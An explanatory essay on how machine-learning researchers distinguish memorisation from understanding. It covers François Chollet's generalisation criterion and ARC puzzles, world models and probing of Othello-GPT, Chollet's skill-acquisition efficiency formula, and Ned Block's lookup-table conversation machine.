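# Memorisation, understanding and world models in machine learning

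## What the terms mean, and how two questions came to be treated as one

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer system learns a task from examples, without a programmer spelling out the steps. A system that gives right answers may have memorised, meaning that it stored the examples, or something close to them, and returns what it stored. Or it may have learned something more general that also works on new cases, which people often call "understanding". The two are harder to tell apart in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn by predicting the next word in huge collections of text. Those collections cover so much ground that researchers often struggle to say whether a given question is new to the system.

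On 15 December 2023 François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher then at Google, wrote on the social network X that "too few people understand the distinction between memorization and understanding". In the post, which the website Upcarta reproduces, he called it "a very pragmatic behavior distinction" that depends on whether a system is capable of broad generalization. He dismissed as "lofty" the question of whether the system has an internal world model, meaning, roughly, something inside the system that stands in for part of the world outside it.

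Chollet thereby separated the question of what a system contains from the question of what it can do. To find out what it contains, researchers have to inspect its internals, but to find out how widely it succeeds on cases nobody prepared it for, they only have to test it on such cases. His proposal, which can be called the generalisation criterion, uses only testing to decide between memorisation and understanding.

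### Memorisation and generalisation in one example

An engineer might train a system to add two whole numbers, each between 0 and 999. There are 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 possible questions. The engineer picks 200,000 of them at random and gives the system these questions with their answers, which are the training data. The other 800,000 questions, which the engineer holds back to check what the system has learnt, are the test data. The training distribution is the range of cases, with their frequencies, from which the training data come. Here it includes every pair of numbers from 0 to 999, all equally likely, and excludes any pair containing a larger number.

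A lookup table is the simplest system that answers every training question correctly. It is a stored list that pairs each input with its output, and it computes nothing. It scores zero on the test data because it has no entry for any of those questions. If 80,000 of the test questions had been in the training data by mistake, which researchers call contamination, the table would score 10 per cent on the test but would be no better at adding.

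Memorisation is success that depends on having stored the particular training examples, or close variants of them. Generalisation is success on cases that were not in the training data. Suppose the engineer changes the table so that it returns the stored answer to 347 + 582 when given 582 + 347. The table can now answer some questions that were not in its training data, but each of these answers still depends on one stored example. This is why the definition of memorisation includes close variants.

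A table can also hold all one million sums. It then never fails within its range, but it has no entry for 1,000 + 1. The largest sum is 1,998, which fits in 11 binary digits, or bits, because 2¹¹ = 2,048. The answers therefore take up 11 million bits, or about 1.4 megabytes.

The method that children learn at school is much smaller. It works from right to left, one column at a time, and stores only the result for each combination of two digits and a carry of 0 or 1. That makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 results, each between 0 and 19. At 5 bits each, they take up 1,000 bits, plus a short instruction to write down the last digit, carry the rest and move one column to the left. The method works for 1,000 and for numbers of any length. It also contains a small lookup table, so storing and computing are not as opposed as they look. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026), a paper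 on memory in AI systems, draws the contrast in general terms: a lookup table maps previously seen inputs to stored outputs, while a function maps any input to a principled output.

A system that fills the gaps between stored answers falls between the table and the rule. It might store only the sums of multiples of ten, from 0 + 0 up to 990 + 990, which is 10,000 entries, a hundredth of the full table. For 347 + 582, it finds the four surrounding stored questions, whose answers are 920, 930, 930 and 940, and takes an average that gives more weight to the nearer ones. The result is 929, which is correct. Because sums rise evenly, this system gives the same answers as one that carries digits for all numbers up to 990. But 5,000 + 5,000 has no surrounding entries, and if the system falls back on the nearest stored question, it returns 1,980. The method also needs a task on which answers change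 smoothly. If the engineer asks only for the last digit of each sum, every stored answer is 0, so the system always returns 0.

Chollet thinks language models work by a richer version of gap-filling, or interpolation. In remarks reproduced in the forum discussion *Francois Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, he describes them as stores of small programs. He says they can interpolate not just between stored items but between whole programs, which in his view "only yields local generalization". People fill gaps too. *How Can We Characterize Human Generalization*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, lists several ways people generalise, including judging new objects by their similarity to familiar ones and using simple or abstract rules.

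Nobody has drawn a sharp line between memorising and generalising. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in large language models, defines memorisation roughly as learning with little generalisation, without setting an exact boundary. In its examples, repeating a fact from the training text takes no generalisation, imitating a person's choice of words and sentence structure takes some, and writing a new creative story takes a lot.

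Some tasks require memorising. A system has to store the capital of France, because no rule yields it. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (2024) makes this point and adds that stored facts can also do harm, as when a system keeps naming a former president as the current one. People decide beforehand which tasks call for memory and which, like recognising an unfamiliar kind of vase, call for generalisation. Classical learning theory treated memorisation as the opposite of generalisation, a symptom of a model that has fitted the noise in its data. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), which covers systems that produce new text or images, treats memory as the basis of generalisation. If that is right, finding stored examples inside a system does not show that it can only memorise.

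### Degrees of generalisation

Chollet's use of "broad" in his post goes back to his earlier work. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which also proposes measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, informally defines generalisation as the ability to handle situations or tasks that differ from previously encountered ones. It distinguishes two readings of "previously encountered". System-centric generalisation requires only that the situation or task be new to the system, while developer-aware generalisation requires that it also be new to the developers, who could otherwise have built knowledge of it into the system.

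Chollet holds that a system generalises only where there is novelty and uncertainty. In his usage, a sorting program that has been proved correct does not "generalise" to all lists, and a noughts-and-crosses program that runs through every possible position does not generalise either. By the same reasoning, a carrying rule typed in by a programmer in the addition example shows no generalisation, however many sums it gets right, whereas a system that arrived at the rule from 200,000 examples does generalise, at least in the system-centric sense. Applying the criterion therefore requires knowing where a system's behaviour came from as well as what the behaviour is.

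Above the level of no generalisation, Chollet's scale has these degrees:

- Local generalisation, or robustness, is the ability to handle new points from a known distribution, for a single task or a well-defined set of known tasks, after a sufficiently dense sampling of examples. His example is a program that tells unseen photographs of cats from unseen photographs of dogs after training on many labelled ones.
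- Broad generalisation, or flexibility, is the ability to handle a broad category of tasks and environments without further human intervention, including situations that the creators of the system could not have foreseen. A robot that can walk into a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee would qualify.
- Extreme generalisation is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract commonalities with earlier ones, across a wide range of domains.

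A system that learnt from sums up to 999 and then answers unseen sums in that range has generalised locally. If it can also add seven-digit numbers, it has gone beyond its training distribution, though it is still doing the one task it learnt. That is more than local generalisation requires but much less than broad generalisation, which would mean handling, without help, things like subtraction, a smudged shopping bill and a number notation that the engineer had never thought of. Chollet's degrees are qualitative, so no figure marks where local ends and broad begins. In 2019, before today's large language models, he wrote that even the most advanced AI systems arguably fell short of broad generalisation, and that only living beings showed extreme generalisation.

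### What people mean by a world model

The idea of a world model goes back at least to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. In 1943 he suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head could use it to try out alternatives and choose the best before acting. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea from Craik to today's AI laboratories and finds no agreement on what such a model represents, how faithfully it does so, or how to detect it.

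In research on language models, "world model" usually means an internal state that researchers can decode. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) defines world models as internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules governing how those states change over time. Language models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through successive layers of numbers called activations. To look for a world model, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads one piece of information from the activations. The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* explains the method with Othello-GPT, a network that learnt to make legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. There, the probe reads the position on the board. In a network that adds numbers, the obvious thing to probe for would be the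 carry.

The term has a more formal sense in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. There, a world model uses the current state *s*ₜ and the system's action *a*ₜ to predict the next state, or a probability distribution *P*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) over the possible next states. A planner can run the model forward by feeding each prediction back in as the current state, and so compare several courses of action without carrying out any of them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes reserving the term for systems that maintain an internal representation of state, model how it changes over time and, where relevant, under intervention, and generate testable predictions.

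Other definitions require causal structure. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, quotes one that says world models "preserve the causal structure of the environment" as far as the agent's tasks demand. She also describes a scale by Jacob Andreas, a professor at MIT, which ranks models by the questions they can help to answer. A lookup table, which has fixed answers to fixed questions, is at the bottom. A map of the solar system comes next and shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows their relative positions tomorrow. A simulator that includes gravity is at the top, and can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. Only the simulator can show this, because the orrery reproduces the planets' motion without representing its causes.

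Video generators such as OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo are also called world models because their clips appear to follow physical laws and stay consistent from one moment to the next. Gupta and Pruthi exclude this use because a plausible video doesn't establish that the generator internally tracks states and how they change. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li distinguishes between renderers, which produce images; simulators, which predict how states change; and planners, which propose actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* adopts this distinction in part. A renderer can produce very realistic futures and still be unreliable for deciding what to do if it loses track of objects that are out of view.

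The stricter senses of "world model" all involve an internal representation that tracks the states of some part of the world and the rules by which they change. This is the meaning that matters for Chollet's contrast. A claim that a system "has a world model" still needs scrutiny, because evidence that a board position can be decoded from the system's internal state is quite different from evidence that the system contains a causal simulator.

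### Why the two questions run together

A lookup table ranks lowest both on Andreas's scale of models and on any scale of generalisation. In people, the two scales also roughly match higher up. Someone with a good mental map of a city can usually find a way round a closed street, so when we see someone do this, we tend to infer that they have such a map. Chollet describes a similar habit with chess. We can safely infer that a strong human player is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player needed general intelligence to learn it. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because it acquires its skill in a different way. The link between inner models and wide competence may likewise be specific to people.

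The word "understanding" adds to the confusion because people use it for both the inner model and the competence. Mitchell grants that the word is ill-defined, but says that one thing that seems key to human understanding is having world models, "compressed, simulatable models of how aspects of the world work". Chollet has used the word similarly. In a remark of October 2025, which Willison (2025) filed under teaching on his weblog, he described understanding as a process of "creating and debugging your own mental models". He was talking about people, so he did not contradict his post, but the two together could confuse readers. In *Machine understanding*, a review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues observe that people use evidence about what machines "understand" to make claims about how intelligent and how safe they are, so those claims can depend on which meaning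 the speaker had in mind. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, which Mitchell also reports, respondents split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense", a phrase the survey statement did not define.

Some people join the two questions deliberately, on the hypothesis that world models produce broad generalisation. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then at Meta, observed that machine-learning systems need enormous numbers of trials and still do not drive as reliably as people. He suggested that the ability to learn world models might explain the difference. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) presents this ability, to learn "internal models of how the world works", as a possible key to human-level AI. The conjecture is reasonable and may well be true. But it presupposes that world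 models and broad generalisation are different things, and people overlook it once they define one as the other.

Failures are then treated as evidence of how a system works inside. Descartes reasoned this way in 1637, in a passage that Chollet quotes. He argued that machines might do some things better than we do, but that their failures at others would reveal that they were not acting through understanding. Mitchell describes a modern case, a network for classifying skin lesions. In its training photographs, malignant lesions appeared more often next to a ruler, and the network came to treat rulers as a sign of malignancy. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut because it predicts the right answer in the training data but fails when conditions change. Mitchell concludes that the network did not understand what a lesion is, and the conclusion has some support because researchers had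 identified the shortcut itself. Often they have only the failure as evidence. Quanta Magazine reports on a language model that gave nearly perfect directions in Manhattan until researchers blocked one per cent of the streets, and attributes the collapse in performance to the lack of a coherent street map. That explanation is plausible, but the same collapse would occur if the model had a decent map and no way of using it to plan a detour.

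Successful probes lead to the opposite leap. Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, wrote in his August 2023 letter *Does AI Understand the World* that no widely agreed scientific test shows whether a system really understands, so the question was one for philosophy. He then called the work on Othello-GPT a compelling demonstration that language models build world models, and said he was comfortable concluding from such models that "to some extent, they do understand the world". But the evidence came from the internal workings of one network that plays one board game, and it tells us little about the separate question of how well language models cope with unfamiliar tasks.

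By the time of Chollet's post, "world model" had become the usual opposite of "memorisation". The title of the article in The Gradient offers world models and "just surface statistics" as the alternatives. Mitchell describes the debate in similar terms. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, asserts that next-word prediction teaches a network a world model, while critics such as Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University answer that the networks retrieve approximately from a vast memorised store. Mitchell adds a middle option, a large collection of brittle shortcuts. These are all claims about mechanism, whereas Chollet contrasts memorisation with a kind of performance. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he described it as "the ability to adapt to things you've not been prepared for", and he denied that the difference was merely semantic.

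### Four combinations

If the questions are separate, their answers can combine in four ways. "Narrow" in the table covers both local generalisation and no generalisation. The cells are empty because the definitions alone are not enough to determine where any real system belongs.

| | World model found | World model not found |
|---|---|---|
| Broad generalisation | | |
| Narrow generalisation | | |

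All four combinations are logically possible, because breadth depends on how many kinds of case a system handles, while having a world model depends on what the system represents. Some combinations may be more common than others. If LeCun's conjecture is right, all systems that generalise broadly will have world models.

Two of the combinations are easy to imagine. A household robot might make coffee in kitchens it had never entered, and engineers might be able to read a map of each room and a forecast of the robot's next movement from its internal state. The table of a million sums generalises narrowly, or not at all, and contains no model of anything.

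A network can have a world model and still generalise only narrowly, because the definition requires only a model of a part of the world of any size. A network could represent one board game perfectly and be useless for everything else. It could also hold information that a probe can easily extract but that its own later layers never use.

Broad generalisation with no world model found is the combination people resist most, and it can come about in two ways. Inspection may miss a model, since a probe detects only what researchers have trained it to detect. Or the system may have no model. According to Quanta Magazine, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on world models by the late 1980s because "the world is its own best model". A robot with good sensors can look at the kitchen again whenever it needs to know where the cup is. Whether such a robot could generalise broadly is an empirical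 question, which Chollet's definition of broad generalisation leaves open because it refers to tasks, environments and the absence of human help, not to world models.

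## The argument for judging a system by how broadly it generalises

Chollet has never set out his case in numbered steps, but the parts are in his 2019 paper, his interviews and his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, whose chapter on the future of AI he finished after March 2025. Put together, they run roughly like this:

1. With enough stored examples, or enough knowledge that its engineers build in, a system can reach any level of skill at a fixed task.
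2. High skill at a task that the engineers knew in advance therefore doesn't show that the system could cope with anything else.
3. The world keeps producing situations for which nobody prepared the system.
4. What people want from understanding, as opposed to memory, is success in those situations.
5. Researchers can test for that success. Asking whether the system has a world model gets them nowhere, because the answer is nearly always a trivial yes.
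6. So researchers should tell understanding from memorisation by how broadly a system generalises.

Steps 1, 3 and 5 are claims about machines and the world, so evidence can count for or against them. Step 4 is a decision about how to use the word "understanding", and someone who means something else by it can reject the step. The textbook makes step 4 plausible by comparing two students. One who has memorised the last three years of exam questions may do as well on an old paper as one who knows the subject, so a teacher who wants to tell them apart sets a new problem.

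### Buying skill

Chollet supports the claim about stored examples with a modified lookup table. An ordinary table fails on any situation it doesn't contain. His version finds the most similar stored situation and returns the action paired with it. Engineers can generate unlimited video-game play, so they can add entries until every situation that comes up is close to a stored one and the table plays well. But extra entries never improve how far it generalises beyond what it stores, because that depends only on how it measures similarity.

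Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which learnt the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. It could only play a restricted version, with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, within days people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. Engineers can also give a system skill by building knowledge into it, as IBM did with Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chollet says that researchers learnt little or nothing about human thought from Deep Blue.

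For some tasks, "enough" would be more than anyone could collect. A table that covered every combination of 30 features with ten values each would need 10³⁰ entries. Chollet cites a finding that 30 million training situations were not enough for a deep-learning model (a many-layered neural network) to learn to drive in a plain supervised setting. So if a system does well at a task as varied as driving, it must be using a more compact method than storing every case. Still, doing well at driving doesn't show that the system could do anything else, and Chollet's argument depends only on that point.

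### Why new cases keep coming

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned Chollet's views most closely, in the June 2024 episode *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. He said that large language models see nearly everything, and asked why it should then matter whether they can handle what they haven't seen.

Chollet's first reason was that the space of possible tasks is infinite, so training on millions of them covers almost none of it. This is weak by itself, because the carrying rule for addition covers infinitely many sums and a system can learn it from a finite number. His second reason, that the world changes every day, is better. He compared life to a strategy game in which the player has never visited some parts of the map and knows others only as they used to be. A player with complete and permanent information could memorise a route between every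 pair of points. Without that information, the player has to work out routes while playing. He added that many insects survive on behaviour that evolution has fixed in their genes, and that evolution would have given us a fixed program too if our surroundings had been static enough.

He also conceded to Patel that memorisation can automate almost anything where a job doesn't change, and that this might "potentially" be true of most jobs. Willison quotes a similar remark from February 2024, that memorisation works as long as a system doesn't need to adapt to novelty. The criterion is therefore a poor guide to how useful or disruptive a system will be, because it measures an ability that matters only to the extent that circumstances change. They change more for a system driving in a new country than for one processing standard forms.

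### Why Chollet sets the world-model question aside

On 17 February 2024, two days after OpenAI unveiled Sora, its video generator, Chollet applied the argument to video generators in a thread on X. He granted that they have a model of physics, but wrote that the real questions are whether that model is accurate and whether it generalises.

It's easy to see why he thought that answering yes established little. A generator that makes a dropped cup fall rather than float must have learnt something about how cups behave, but that could be a general regularity about falling objects or a crude rule that fails when the cup is upside down. Because the answer is yes in both cases, an engineer can't use it to decide whether to rely on the generator as a simulator.

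But Chollet's dismissal of the question works only if "model" means anything inside a system that helps it predict, because then the answer is trivially yes. If "model" means an internal representation that tracks states and the rules by which they change, the answer can easily be no. Researchers had to build probes to find out whether Othello-GPT, a network that learnt legal moves in a board game, kept track of the board.

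Researchers who study video generators have also moved from asking what a system contains to testing how it performs. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* (Motamed, 2026) begins with the dispute over whether these generators learn world models or merely predict pixels. Sceptics point out that a generator can produce realistic video just by reproducing common patterns from its training data. To settle the dispute, the paper introduces a test called Physics-IQ, which covers areas such as optics, magnetism and the behaviour of fluids. The abstract claims that a system can solve the test only by deeply understanding physical principles. Chollet's point that skill can come from extra training data is a reason to doubt this, because developers can train on scenes like those in the test once it is public.

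Chollet treats reasoning in much the same way. In remarks reproduced in *Francois Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, he calls the question of whether language models can reason "in many ways, the wrong question" and asks instead whether they can adapt to novelty. He separates two abilities that are both called reasoning. The first is retrieving a known method and putting in new values, as most people can do with the method they learnt at school for solving *ax* + *b* = *c*. The second is working out how to find *x* without having learnt the method, which someone who knew only how to add, subtract, multiply and divide might still manage. Both people would give the same answers to a page of these equations, so to tell them apart an examiner needs a kind of problem for which neither has a stored method.

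Chollet uses "memorisation" in a wider sense than the everyday one. In October 2024 he clarified that he had never meant a literal lookup table. His definition includes storing a procedure and running it on new inputs, and he told Patel that a child who learns to add is memorising a program. A child who applies the carrying rule to an unseen sum is therefore retrieving by his definition, but generalising if memorisation means only depending on stored examples or close variants of them.

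The difference affects what counts as evidence. If a language model correctly answers sums that were not in its training data, it hasn't merely stored sums, but Chollet would say that it has stored a way of adding. Evidence against his view would have to come from success at tasks for which the model has no stored procedure.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

In the 2019 paper, Chollet tried to express the idea mathematically. He defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the tasks required it to generalise.

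The definition separates a learner from what it produces. The method that trains a neural network to play a game is the "intelligent system", and the trained network is a "skill program". Chollet attributes skill to the program and intelligence to the system that generates it, and he thinks people confuse the two because they occur together in humans.

To measure knowledge, he uses algorithmic complexity. The complexity *H*(*s*) of a string of symbols *s* is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. *H*(*s*₁ | *s*₂) is the length of the shortest program that produces *s*₁ when *s*₂ comes free of charge, so it is small if *s*₂ already contains most of what *s*₁ needs. For any task, let *Sol* be the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of skill in the final test. Let *Train* be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations, and let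 *IS*₀ be the learning system before training. Three quantities follow:

- Priors are the share of the solution that the system has at the start: *P* = [*H*(*Sol*) − *H*(*Sol* | *IS*₀)] / *H*(*Sol*). Irrelevant knowledge hardly counts.
- Experience is the relevant information that training provides, added up over the steps *t*: *E* = Σₜ [*H*(*Sol* | *IS*ₜ) − *H*(*Sol* | *IS*ₜ, *data*ₜ)] / *H*(*Sol*). If a system fails to absorb a lesson and needs it again, the lesson counts again.
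- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing when the starting system and the best training program are both to hand: *GD* = *H*(*Sol* | *Train*, *IS*₀) / *H*(*Sol*). It is zero if the simplest way to succeed in training also succeeds in the test. (Chollet's wording describes the share that these two explain, but his formula gives the remainder.)

For one task and one course of training, the score is then proportional to

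*GD* / (*P* + *E*).

The full formula multiplies this by the level of skill and by the value someone places on the task. It then weights each successful course of training by its probability and averages over all tasks in the chosen range.

Suppose two systems each start with a tenth of the solution, so *P* = 0.1, and go through lessons that contain another four tenths. One learns each lesson the first time, so *E* = 0.4, while the other needs each lesson twice, so *E* = 0.8. If *GD* is 0.5 for both, the quick learner scores 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 and the slow one scores 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, although they end up equally skilled.

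Keeping training examples can help a system generalise, although memory and generalisation are usually contrasted. In an example from the paper, a system learns that the point −0.75 on a line has the label "false" and the point 0.15 has the label "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if above zero". The next point is −0.1 and its label is "true", so the rule fails. A program that keeps both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, because −0.1 is 0.25 away from 0.15 and 0.65 away from −0.75. This program is longer, but Chollet says it is better prepared for the uncertain future.

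Five years later he told Patel that the program that generalises best is the shortest one. This seems to conflict with his earlier statement, but both can be true if short rules do best when new cases resemble the old ones and spare information helps when they don't.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a given output. Chollet speaks of approximating it and offers his definition as a useful guide, without claiming it is the only correct one. To compare systems in practice, he recommends choosing ones that can learn the same tasks and start with similar knowledge, fixing a level of skill, and seeing which reaches it with less experience.

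The score also differs from the criterion in his December 2023 post, which is how broadly a system generalises. The formula also penalises a system for the resources it needed to reach that breadth. A system that had to train on the whole internet to become flexible could therefore meet the criterion and still score badly on efficiency.

### Turing and Brooks

The mathematician Alan Turing put behaviour ahead of inner workings before Chollet did. In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

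Chollet rejects Turing's imitation game as a test. He says that it relies on unreliable human judges who have no clear definition of what they are judging, and that Turing meant it largely as a device in a philosophical argument. His reasoning suggests a further objection, that developers know the task is conversation and can prepare for it by collecting conversations in advance. He does approve of another idea in Turing's paper, that a machine might acquire skills by learning as a child does.

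Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who gave up on world models, argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that researchers should build complete robots and run them in the real world. His robots linked sensing to action through layers of simple control. Chollet shares his preference for situations that haven't been prepared in advance, but judging a system by how broadly it generalises doesn't require Brooks's view that robots can do without a model of their surroundings. Chollet's *Deep Learning with Python* says Waymo's self-driving cars can handle a large variety of situations because they maintain a literal three-dimensional model of the world around them.

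### The objection from training history

Applying this criterion requires knowing what a system was trained on as well as how it behaves. Suppose two systems give identical answers to the same hundred puzzles, but one was trained on millions of similar puzzles and the other on none. Chollet would credit only the second with adapting to something new.

Chollet made nearly this point when Patel asked what he would conclude if a language model scored 80 per cent on ARC, a set of grid puzzles that he designed to resist memorisation. He answered that he would first have to look at how the developers had achieved the score, because a model trained on millions of such puzzles would still be using memorisation. So the answers alone are not enough to judge the model. The philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply.

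The best reply is that a system's history matters here because it affects how much the test results show. A teacher asks whether a student had seen the exam paper beforehand to find out whether the marks reflect the student's ability, not to make a claim about the student's brain. If she doubts the marks, she can set another paper. Similarly, further tests on unfamiliar kinds of puzzle should separate the two systems. If no new task ever did, the criterion would give no reason to treat them differently, since it concerns what a system can do, though they would still get different scores for efficiency.

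I find no fault in this reply as a matter of logic, but Chollet doesn't always keep breadth and efficiency apart.

In *Deep Learning with Python*, François Chollet accepts that OpenAI's o3 model showed signs of genuine fluid intelligence when it did well on ARC in December 2024. But he objects to how the model found its answers, citing the cost and saying that the result felt more like cracking a code with a supercomputer than like nimble human reasoning.

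In practice, outsiders often cannot check a model's history because companies do not disclose what went into its training. Chollet's remedy was to keep 200 of the original ARC's 600 evaluation tasks private. He concedes that this does not fully solve the problem, because someone who generated hundreds of millions of puzzles would cover enough of the possibilities to score very highly.

### The objection that "new" has no agreed measure

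Chollet illustrates his two kinds of reasoning with two kinds of pupil. Some do their homework and get fair marks but can't go beyond what they have memorised, while others pay no attention in class and improvise their way through the tests. Replying to these remarks in *Francois Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, a forum member who disagreed asked why the weaker pupil couldn't be GPT-4 and the stronger one GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. If the pupils differ only in degree, a larger or better model might turn one into the other, and Chollet's description doesn't rule this out.

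Patel raised a harder case, in which Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book and a dictionary for a language with fewer than 200 living speakers, and the model could then translate it. Patel took this as evidence that the model had learnt something new. Chollet replied that he would assume it had reused a suitable template from its vast training data, but he didn't identify the template. Patel later complained that whenever models deal with novelty, Chollet calls it interpolation. The complaint has some force, because a model's success can never count against the claim that models only retrieve templates if the template doesn't have to be identified.

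Demanding complete novelty does not solve the problem either. Chollet writes in his textbook that nobody, however intelligent, could respond to a situation that had nothing in common with anything they had met before. People cope because a fairly small number of elements keep recurring in different combinations, an idea he calls the kaleidoscope hypothesis. A person from the seventeenth century who saw a jet might describe it as a large, loud metal bird. A "new" situation therefore has to be a new combination of familiar parts, and combinations can be more or less new.

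Breadth also depends on which tasks count. Chollet notes that people are good at finding a short route through a few points but do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest one. He concludes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense and that anyone measuring intelligence has to state the range of tasks. He chooses tasks that matter to humans and admits that the value of one range over another is subjective.

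Chollet largely accepts that the difference is one of degree. He agreed with Patel that people move along a spectrum between pattern matching and true reasoning, and that language models had covered the earliest part of it. A difference of degree is enough to compare systems, because two systems with the same training data can be given the same unfamiliar tasks, and one may handle more of them.

Chollet has said he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapts to a task that its training data didn't contain. He has already revised his view in response to evidence, after the o3 result. Willison quotes his January 2025 assessment that passing the first version of ARC shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" but gives little indication of how much.

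This reply keeps the criterion but replaces the original post's either-or distinction with a scale that has no agreed unit. The quantity *GD* was meant to supply one, but nobody can compute it, and estimating it would require knowing the training data. In practice, someone has to argue for each test that its tasks are unlike what the system was trained on.

### The objection from mental models

In October 2025, Chollet said that people come to understand things by building and correcting their own mental models. This is in tension with his earlier dismissal of the world-model question. If understanding means having such models, it seems he should look for them inside the machine.

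The tension recurs in Chollet's textbook, which makes it harder to dismiss as a slip. There he writes that people build abstract models of their situation as they go and use them to anticipate possible futures. For example, he says a deep-learning model would need tens of thousands or even millions of trial launches to learn to land a rocket on the Moon, while people with a physical theory can work out the solution and succeed in one or a few attempts. He also equates what Descartes called understanding with the ability to draw reusable abstractions from experience, which describes a mechanism.

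One way to reconcile the statements is to separate how we recognise understanding from what produces it. Solving the teacher's brand-new problem shows that a student understands, and her mental models may explain why she can solve it. Chollet can consistently hold both views as long as he does not make the mechanism part of the definition of understanding. If he does, a machine that coped with every new situation without building models would not count as understanding, and whether a machine understands would depend on the question he called lofty.

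His distinction between a learner and its products suggests another way. Othello-GPT's representation of the board is a finished product that serves one game. Chollet values people's ability to make a new model when the situation calls for one, and a system could contain many finished models without having that ability. On this reading, he objects to counting the models a system already has, which fits well with the October remark about "creating and debugging". The ability to create models would also show up in behaviour, because a system that had it should do better in situations its existing models don't cover.

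However, this reading weakens step 5. If broad generalisation in practice depends on building models, then signs of model-building inside a system are evidence about how it will cope with new tasks, and they might be available before anyone has devised those tasks. Chollet himself predicted performance from mechanism when he told Patel that language models were limited to local generalisation because each is "a big parametric curve".

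## Thought experiments and accounts of understanding that look inside the system

Knowing what happens inside a system can help researchers predict how it will behave. Some philosophers go further and hold that the inner workings partly determine whether a system thinks or understands, so perfect behaviour would not be enough if those workings were of the wrong kind.

### A machine that looks up every reply

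In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block argued against the view that intelligence is just a capacity for intelligent behaviour. He first improved the view, because Turing's test relies on a human judge and judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about 200 lines imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords. It ranked "father" above "everybody", so if someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it gave one of its stock replies about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

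Block therefore dropped the judge and defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He chose "capacity" so that people who are paralysed, or who are only pretending to be stupid, still count as intelligent. He also granted, for the sake of argument, that "sensible" could have a non-circular definition.

Then he described a machine that fits the definition. The number of strings of sentences that a typist could type in an hour is finite. A large team goes through them and keeps the ones that read as a conversation in which the second speaker always replies sensibly, perhaps as a particular person would. The machine stores the list. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, it finds the strings that begin with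 A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he is good at chess. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

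He does not require an intelligent system to process information as we do. If Martians wrote for our journals and made films that we enjoyed, he says, it would be chauvinistic to call them unintelligent just because their minds worked differently from ours. His argument rules out only one kind of processing, a very simple search through an enormous memory. He admits that he can't say much about the "richness" that such a search lacks.

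### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

A natural reply is that Block's machine could not exist. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of 100 words, and 100 words take less than a minute to say. Most of these strings are gibberish, but leaving them out still leaves too many. Block uses an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. That gives 10⁷⁵ strings of five such sentences, while the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. For an hour's conversation he allows 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. So a real system that converses well about whatever comes up cannot be looking up whole conversations.

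Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible. He takes his opponents to be saying what intelligence is, and such a claim has to hold in every conceivable case. If someone defined "life" in a way that made paper clips alive, we could reject the definition without having a better one. He adds, less persuasively, that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere in the universe, in which case the list could fit into a head-sized space.

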